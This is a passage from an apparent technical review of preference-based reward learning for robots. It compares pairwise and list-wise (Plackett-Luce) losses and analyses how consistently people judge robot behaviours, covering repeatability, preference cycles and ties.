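The other five assumptions remain. The person must still have transitive preferences, one fixed reward function and one noise level, and the formula has no term for ties. A mixture of reward functions can allow for several users, but it still assumes that each function is fixed.

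The list-wise loss also depends more on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why a near-copy of the quick handover distorted the Plackett-Luce fit but not the pairwise one. Its estimates are more precise than those from the pairwise loss when the model is right, but can be further off when the model is wrong.

Models other than Plackett-Luce can also learn from whole lists. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) studies a wider family of models, in which a person adds random noise to the value of each item and reports either the full order or only the winner. With normally distributed noise, independence of irrelevant alternatives would no longer hold exactly. But to handle near-copies properly, a model would also need to let similar behaviours share some of their noise.

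### A vision-language model as the ranker

The most direct comparison of the two losses on a robot task is in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, did all the ranking, so the study tests the loss but not how consistently people rank.

A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each round, the arm made one attempt, and the program drew three, four or five images at random from its stored attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images by progress, with instructions such as to rank an image higher if the drawer was farther open. The program requested 728 rankings, four in each of 182 rounds, and kept updating the reward network and the arm's policy. The rankings compared single moments instead of complete behaviours, and they had right answers, unlike rankings by personal taste.

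Katkuri and colleagues trained one set of policies with the list-wise loss and another by breaking the same kind of rankings into pairs. They also tested two methods that showed the model only two images at a time. The first made 728 requests, each asking which image was better. The second, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, had the model describe both images before choosing, which doubled the number of requests. The table gives the average success rate over five runs. The oracle in the last row did not depend on the model's judgments.

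| Method | Images per question | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-wise loss | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| List-wise loss | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| List-wise loss | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairwise questions | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
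| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, the success rate was 52% with the list-wise loss and 54% with the pairwise loss, and the pairwise loss did better in six of the nine comparisons. The largest gap favoured the list-wise loss: on the button-pressing task with lists of five images, its success rate was 26%, against 7% for the pairwise loss. The p-value for that gap was 0.045 before correction for the number of comparisons and 0.405 after.

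Katkuri and colleagues call the list-wise loss competitive because, in each task, at least one list length did about as well as the other methods, or better. But this gives the list-wise loss three chances per task, one for each list length, while each method that uses two images has only one.

The study could only have detected a very large difference between the two losses. For closing the door with five images, the five runs with rankings broken into pairs succeeded 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% of the time. With results that variable, the success rates of the two losses would have had to differ by about 85 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the study doesn't show that they work equally well.

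Longer lists did not clearly help either. The rankings of five contained ten times as many pairs as the pairwise questions, yet the average success rate was 54% with the list-wise loss, 48% with rankings broken into pairs and 55% with pairwise questions. On the door task, every method did far worse than the oracle, so the model's rankings or the choice of images may have limited learning more than the loss did.

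A small additional test supports this. With one ranking of three randomly drawn images per round, the robot trained with the list-wise loss opened the drawer 27% of the time over three runs. Choosing images from different stages of the task instead raised this to 93%. This effect is much larger than any difference between the losses, although three runs are very few.

### HALO's rankings come from a formula

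*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) used the list-wise loss to train a reward function for a wheeled robot that navigates by camera. At each moment, the function scores 25 possible actions, made by combining five speeds with five turning rates. The training data ranked these actions from best to worst, but no person ranked them.

Annotators reviewed recordings of robots driven by people and answered five yes-or-no questions. Four asked whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up. The fifth asked whether it was in danger or behaving badly. A formula then scored each action. The further an action was from the driver's, the lower its score, and the answers controlled how quickly the score fell. The program sorted the actions by score. In dangerous scenes, it replaced the driver's action with a safer one, usually slower and with a sharp turn. The paper states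 that this safer action always comes first, but the formula makes every score negative in those scenes, which would put the safer action last.

Five yes-or-no answers can produce at most 32 different rankings for a given driver action and its safer replacement, while someone ordering 25 actions freely could produce more than $10^{25}$. Almost all the detail in HALO's rankings therefore comes from the formula. Annotators could also reuse their answers until the scene changed, so many of the rankings from about 140,000 video frames are based on the same answers.

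Seneviratne and colleagues tested HALO's reward function on a real robot, with ten attempts per method in each of three settings. A policy trained on this reward reached the goal in 80% of attempts at an outdoor crosswalk, 90% in low light and 80% in a hallway with glass walls. A policy trained the same way on a hand-written reward succeeded in 50%, 10% and 0% of attempts, even though the hand-written reward used a laser distance sensor. A standard planner with the same sensor succeeded in 80%, 100% and 0%, failing in the hallway because the sensor did not detect the glass.

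This is good evidence that simple human answers can improve on a hand-written reward, but not that the list-wise loss works better than a pairwise one, because the researchers did not train a version on pairs. HALO's full loss also has three other terms, including one that fits the formula's scores directly, so the ranking was not the only source of information. The researchers justify the list-wise loss on computational grounds, since 25 actions form 300 pairs at every moment.

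### Earlier uses of the same model

Myers and colleagues had already fitted the Plackett-Luce model to people's rankings of robot motions in 2021. Other robot studies described the model but did not need it. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, for example, five people judged videos of robot hands two at a time, so the program used the pairwise loss.

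Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derived a list-wise loss that trains a policy without learning a reward function first. In the Plackett-Luce formula, they replaced each behaviour's reward with

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes the behaviour's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Minimising the loss makes the actions in higher-ranked behaviours more likely relative to those in lower-ranked ones.

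However, their experiments used pairs. In the simulated tests with the most labels, they used a trained program's estimates to label every pair among 2,500 short clips, which amounts to ranking all the clips. More pairs per clip improved their method in every task but one. A method that first fitted a reward function sometimes did worse with more pairs, and they suspect its reward network fitted the larger set poorly. Extra pairs from the same order therefore don't always help, but these tests don't show whether a list-wise loss would have made better use of the order.

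### Comparing the losses at equal human effort

Longer lists take longer to watch, so the same number of questions can take different amounts of effort. The cleanest test would fit both losses to the same human rankings.

Zhu and colleagues compared the losses in a simulation with three features and 10 to 500 rankings. The list-wise loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four. But the simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, which favours the list-wise loss. Lists of nine may also be too long for people to rank, since Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

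Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) found the opposite in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. Their algorithm chooses which options to show and can use either loss. The version that broke rankings into pairs needed less computation and performed better in their experiments. Much of the computation is saved when choosing the options, because the pairwise version can score a possible list by adding up its pairs, while the list-wise version has to average over the rankings a person might give.

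Lee and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the final policy that improves with longer lists, whereas earlier guarantees did not. With $d$ features and $T$ questions about $K$ options each, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $d/\sqrt{TK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lists of six therefore need a third as many questions as pairs do for the same guarantee. But the total number of options shown, $TK$, is the same either way, so a person would spend just as long watching robot behaviours.

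*Listwise Reward Estimation* measures effort by the number of answers. Its method builds a ranked list from simple comparisons and uses binary search to place each new behaviour, which takes about two answers per behaviour. Its reward estimates were more accurate than those from independent pairs. The method still trains with a pairwise loss, so the gain comes from how it collects the comparisons. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, and one careless answer can put a behaviour in the wrong place relative to several others.

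The sushi study by Azari Soufiani and colleagues fit both kinds of model to the same human rankings, but it treated the full Plackett-Luce fit as the correct answer. None of these robot studies compares the two kinds of model on human rankings. Researchers could do this without collecting new data, because Dennler and colleagues already have ten rankings of robot signals from each of 42 students. They could train one model with each loss on eight of each student's rankings and predict the other two. Counting the pairs each model orders correctly would be a fairer score than the probability of the whole ranking, because the list-wise loss trains directly for that probability.

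## How consistently people judge robot behaviour

The pairwise and list-wise losses both assume that a person has a stable order of preference and reports it with some error. Researchers have to measure whether this is true, because no choice of loss can show it. They use the word "consistency" for three different measurements.

| Measurement | What people do | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|
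| Repeatability | One person answers the same question twice | Carelessness, near-ties or a change of taste |
| Freedom from cycles | One person compares every pair in a set separately | Carelessness, near-ties or competing criteria |
| Agreement | Different people answer the same question | Any of these, or different tastes |

A good score on one measurement is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time is perfectly repeatable, but their preferences form a cycle. Two people with opposite tastes can each be perfectly repeatable and free of cycles, yet never agree with each other.

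*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports how well people agreed with themselves and with each other. Four people scored a robot's movements around humans on two questions, and each scored 200 samples twice. The paper measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when answers match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. On the first question, people's agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" on a common scale for interpreting kappa, while agreement between people was mostly one level lower. Both were generally lower on the second question, and the paper suggests that people differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. Because people scored samples one at a time, these results don't measure how reliably they rank several behaviours.

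### Counting cycles

The standard count of cycles comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. A *circular triad* is a set of three options in which each beats one of the others. If a person compares all pairs among $n$ behaviours, and behaviour $i$ wins $a_i$ times, the number of circular triads is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}$$

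The first term is the number of sets of three behaviours. In a set without a cycle, exactly one behaviour beats the other two, so the sum counts each of these sets once, under its winner. Subtracting the sum leaves the number of circular sets.

Six behaviours form 20 sets of three. If they win 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, one behaviour beats the other two in 10 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 17 of those sets, and the remaining 3 are circular triads. Six behaviours can form at most 8 circular triads, so Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.

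The same formula shows why a single ranking never contains a cycle. The behaviours in a ranking of six always have 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the sum in the formula is always 20. The coefficient is therefore 1 even if the person ordered the list at random.

A small set of separate pairs is also a weak test, because people who guess often avoid cycles by luck. The last column below, from Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, gives the most circular triads a person can have if guessing is to be rejected at roughly the 5% level.

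| Behaviours | Pairs | Circular triads from guessing, on average | Chance that guessing produces none | Most allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 75% | No test possible |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 38% | No test possible |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12% | No test possible |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.75 | 0.2% | 3 |

A failed test means different things depending on what the researcher assumes. Iida explains that taste-testing laboratories assume the products have an order and use the count of cycles to check the judge. In decision analysis, Iida's own field, researchers trust the judge and use the count to check whether the options have an order at all. A researcher who studies handovers can't assume either, and so also needs to ask each person the same questions more than once. Careless people produce different cycles each time, while someone with competing criteria should produce the same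 one.

In *Further contributions to the theory of paired comparisons*, Kendall (1954) saw the chance to detect competing criteria as a reason to ask about pairs instead of collecting rankings.

### Ten repeated pairs per person

The clearest figures on repeatability come from Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, which describes a system for collecting preferences between robot motions. In each video, a simulated arm picked up one of six cans and put it in a bin. The study had 42 participants, half of whom used a conventional interface with two videos side by side. The other half used FARPLS, which added four things:

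- buttons that jumped to key moments, such as a collision or the highest point of the can's path
- charts that showed when a motion was unusual in some respect
- an order of questions that began with clearly different motions
- a message after each repeated pair, which praised people who had given the same answer and suggested a break to those who hadn't

Each person labelled 105 different pairs drawn from 30 motions, plus 10 repeated pairs. The first repeat came after 15 pairs, and the others followed at intervals of 10. Both systems chose the repeats at random from the pairs the person had already labelled.

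| Measure | Conventional | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Time spent labelling | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 0.002 |
| Easy to establish criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
| Confident in the answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Labelling was easy (1–7) | 4.71 | 5.33 | 0.36 |

If a person picks their usual favourite from a pair with probability $p$, two independent answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The conventional group's match rate of 79% corresponds to a $p$ of 0.88, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a difference in reward of 2. For the FARPLS group, $p$ is 0.94 and the difference is 2.8. These figures assume that all pairs are equally hard. If some are harder than others, 0.88 is an upper limit, and no program could correctly predict more than about 88% of the conventional group's new answers. The true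 limit may be lower, because the average repeat came only about six minutes after the original and people may have remembered some of their answers.

People took 39% longer with FARPLS than with the conventional interface. On the same assumption of equal difficulty, one answer carries about 0.47 bits about the person's usual preference with the conventional interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, 43% more. People answered more carefully with FARPLS, but they gave about the same amount of information per minute with either interface.

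Lyu and colleagues did not test the four additions separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. The charts and buttons may have helped people notice what they cared about. With the conventional interface, 8 of the 21 people overlooked the can's orientation and 7 overlooked speed. But the charts also drew attention to the same unusual feature on both occasions, which may have led people to repeat their answers. People may also have learned from the messages that the system was checking them.

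The order of the questions could also have inflated the difference. Every check could draw on the first 15 pairs, so these supplied about 3.5 of each person's 10 repeats on average. FARPLS began with motions from different groups, which should be easier to judge, so its repeats may have been easier. Giving both groups of participants the same repeated pairs would have prevented this problem.

Ten repeats per person are enough to compare two groups but too few to measure one person's consistency. If everyone in the conventional group had a true match rate of 79%, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, close to the 15 observed.

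The same data could also show cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who labels a random 105 of the 435 possible pairs will have compared all three pairs in about 56 sets of three motions. If they guessed every time, about 14 of those sets would be cycles. Lyu and colleagues do not report the number of cycles.

People gave more consistent answers to repeated questions with FARPLS, but they did not find the task significantly easier or feel significantly more confident. Ratings of ease, the main evidence that CMA-ES-IG reduces ranking mistakes, may therefore be a poor substitute for repeating questions.

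### Giving stable people more weight

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, used repeated scenes to decide how much each person's answers should count. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose what a robot should do from five suitable actions. They could choose several if they liked them equally, and chose 2.24 on average. Twenty scenes, the same for everyone, appeared a second time without being marked as repeats.

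Each repeated scene involves five decisions, one for each action, so every person made 100 decisions twice. Each person's weight is the share of those decisions that stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues used these weights when averaging how well AI models predicted the ten people's choices.

The weights are less sensitive than they look because they don't correct for chance. Someone who selected two of the five actions at random each time would repeat 52% of their decisions on average. Someone who selected only one at random would repeat 68%, because most actions would go unselected both times. A careless person can therefore get a higher weight by selecting fewer actions, and even someone who guesses at random gets at least half the weight of someone perfectly consistent. A kappa score, like the one in the navigation study, would fix both problems.

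The weights hardly mattered. The best model scored 74.8 with them, compared with 74.4 for a simple average of its ten individual scores. The small increase means that the more stable people were also slightly easier to predict. Weights of this kind make no difference for a robot that serves one person, and its model of that person's answers has to account for their unreliability.

### A cycle without a mistake

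People can produce a cycle without being careless. Take three handovers that a person judges on speed, height and smoothness, with these orders from best to worst:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Height | B | C | A |
| Smoothness | C | A | B |

If a person compares three robot handovers on speed, smoothness and height, and prefers whichever wins on more criteria, their preferences can form a cycle even though each criterion alone gives a consistent order. This happens when A beats B on speed and smoothness, B beats C on speed and height, and C beats A on height and smoothness.

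No weighted sum of features can reproduce this cycle. It arises because counting wins ignores how large each difference is.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows what a program would make of such answers. It splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. If $\nu_{AB}$ is the strength of the preference for A over B, and so on, scores explain all three preferences exactly when

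$$\nu_{AB} + \nu_{BC} + \nu_{CA} = 0$$

If each preference in the cycle has a strength of 1, the sum is 3 and the part that scores can explain is zero. A Bradley-Terry fit would therefore give the three handovers equal rewards, as if the person were indifferent. Repeating the questions would distinguish this person, who gives the same answers every time, from an indifferent person, who repeats only half of them.

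If the robot asked for a ranking instead, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would each contradict one of the person's preferences, and the other three orders would each contradict two. Which of the first three the person gives may depend on where they start.

People do sometimes answer like this. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) used experimental evidence to argue that a single utility score often cannot represent a person's preferences even approximately. In the experiment, 62 students chose between imaginary marriage partners whose intelligence, looks and wealth followed the same pattern as the three handovers. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle, always in the direction expected if they chose the partner who was better on more criteria. Guessing would produce about as many cycles, but about half would run in the opposite direction.

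### Asking about one criterion at a time

One way to avoid such conflicts is to have people compare attempts on separate criteria instead of overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people watched two attempts at a task, named in their own words the criteria that mattered, and picked the better attempt on each. In one task, a robot arm had to move toast to a plate with a spatula. If one attempt used the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and the other used the spatula but dropped the toast, an overall choice was hard to make and hard to interpret, but people could easily judge hygiene and dropping separately.

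The program learns a separate reward for each criterion by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the answers about that criterion. For the three handovers, it would learn separate orders for speed, height and smoothness, none of which would contain a cycle. The criteria still conflict when the robot has to act, so someone has to decide how much of each to ask for. Torne and colleagues handle this by giving the robot a target for each criterion, and a user can change these targets without retraining it.

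For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave about 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five per pair. Each answer was about 50% faster to give than an overall preference, because people watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. A pair with five answers would still take at least two and a half times as long as a pair with one.

On four tasks with a real arm, the method outperformed the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task where the robot put two objects into containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for a version trained on a matching number of overall comparisons, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points. These results measure how well the robots performed, not how often people repeated their answers, so they support the claim of clearer answers only indirectly.

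The study also gives an example of a person's standards changing as a robot learned to fold shorts. The person first looked at whether each fold happened at all, then at wrinkles and alignment once the robot folded reliably. This change breaks the assumption that the person judges by one fixed reward.

### Contradicting the model without contradicting oneself

Some examples offered as evidence against transitivity show only that a weighted sum doesn't fit a person's preferences. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* argues that preferences are often intransitive, and describes someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. That person can still rank all four robots without a cycle: fast and talkative, slow and silent, slow and talkative, fast and silent. A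 weighted sum can't produce this ranking, because if it rewards both speed and silence, it must put the fast, silent robot first.

The same ambiguity affects a result in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 31 people drew traffic rules for a factory robot and then chose between pairs of routes up to 20 times. One route in each pair usually broke some of the rules to save time. The program assumed that people never make mistakes and discarded every set of weights that conflicted with a choice, which left no weights for 4 of the 31 people.

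Those four may have made mistakes, or they may have cared about something the weighted sum left out. The other 27 may not have been consistent either, since Wilde and colleagues point out that a person can give inaccurate answers that still fit some set of weights.

### Are people's preferences really intransitive?

The best-known experiment on this question is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. People saw the chances as a shaded part of a circle, without numbers. The chances looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so people tended to pick the larger prize. When they compared the two extremes, the difference in chances was obvious and many switched to the safer gamble, so their preferences formed a cycle. Most of the eight students in the main experiment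 showed this cycle over 20 repeats of each pair. Tversky had selected them from 18 because they had shown signs of it in earlier choices, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but not how common they are.

The same pattern could appear when people judge a robot. If each handover in a series is slightly faster and slightly less smooth than the one before, a person might ignore the small loss of smoothness at each step but reject the last handover when comparing it with the first.

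Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), after re-examining Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argue that a person may hold a transitive order at every moment but not always the same one. Any order of A, B and C contains at least one and at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However a person's order varies, the three probabilities must therefore satisfy

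$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

Someone who makes each of these choices 60% of the time has a total of 1.8. Their most frequent choices form a cycle, but a mixture of transitive orders explains their choices. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices fit this kind of model.

A person who always chooses the behaviour that wins on more of the three criteria makes each choice in the cycle every time. The total is 3, which no mixture of transitive preferences can explain. A person who judges by one criterion, chosen at random for each question, makes each choice two thirds of the time. The total is exactly 2, the most such a mixture can produce, so a mixture can explain their behaviour.

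This reply defends transitivity but offers little support for fitting a single reward function. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce even a cycle in which each option is preferred to the next 60% of the time. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, the assumption of one fixed reward is wrong, and a mixture like the one Myers and colleagues fitted would be a better model even for a single person.

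Testing this for robot motions with Tversky's design would be slow. The design uses five options and repeats each pair 20 times, which requires 200 answers. At about 12 seconds per pair, the speed of the conventional FARPLS group, comparing five motions would take roughly 40 minutes.

### Ties, errors and easier questions

Many contradictions probably come from near-ties, and the simplest remedy is to let people say that two behaviours are about equal. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for this answer by adding a threshold $\delta$ that a difference has to overcome:

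$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta - (R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The probability of preferring B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With a threshold of 0.5 and equal rewards, a person says "about equal" 24% of the time. If A's reward is 1 higher, they pick A 62% of the time, B 18% and "about equal" 20%. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses this form for the questions its robots ask.

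Ties need careful handling because they aren't transitive. Someone may see no difference between handovers of 10 and 11 seconds, or of 11 and 12, and still prefer 10 seconds to 12. A program that merged all tied behaviours into one would lose that preference. Answering "about equal" also doesn't show that someone dislikes both options. Some of the people who chose between factory routes wanted neither and were frustrated at having to pick the less bad one.

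Near-ties can't explain every changed answer, since people also click the wrong button or stop paying attention. A program can allow for this with an explicit error rate $\varepsilon$, the share of answers that are pure guesses:

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Asking people to judge easy pairs twice is the way to estimate their error rate. If two rewards differ by 4, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will give the same answer both times in 96% of cases. With an error rate of 10%, meaning that the person picks at random that often, this falls to 88%. Repeating hard pairs is much less informative, because people often change those answers under either model.

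People make fewer errors when the questions are easier, but the robot learns little from a pair in which one motion is plainly better. The buttons and charts in FARPLS were meant to make comparisons easier in a useful way, by helping people see differences that matter to them.

### Rankings that nobody repeated

All these figures come from repeated pairs, choices or scores. None of the robot studies named here reports how often people reproduce their own ranking of the same behaviours, though such a measurement may exist elsewhere. In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023), for instance, people watched four robots cross the same scene in one video and ranked them. The researchers converted the rankings into pairs and gave confidence intervals for the share of people who preferred each method. Those intervals reflect variation across the answers collected, but don't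 show how much of it came from people who would have ranked the robots differently a second time.

The 79% from FARPLS doesn't apply directly to rankings. Someone who ranks sees all the behaviours together. This could make the order more stable, because every comparison has the same context, or less stable, because there is more to remember.

When people rank the same behaviours twice, the way their consistency is scored also matters. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a person who likes speed and gives the quick, high and slow handovers rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would produce exactly the same order twice only 32% of the time, even if their taste never changed. Counting how many pairs keep their order is more informative. On average 67% would, with 79% for quick and slow and 61% for each of the other two pairs. If people reversed quick and slow as often as the other pairs, the model would be wrong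 about how they make mistakes.
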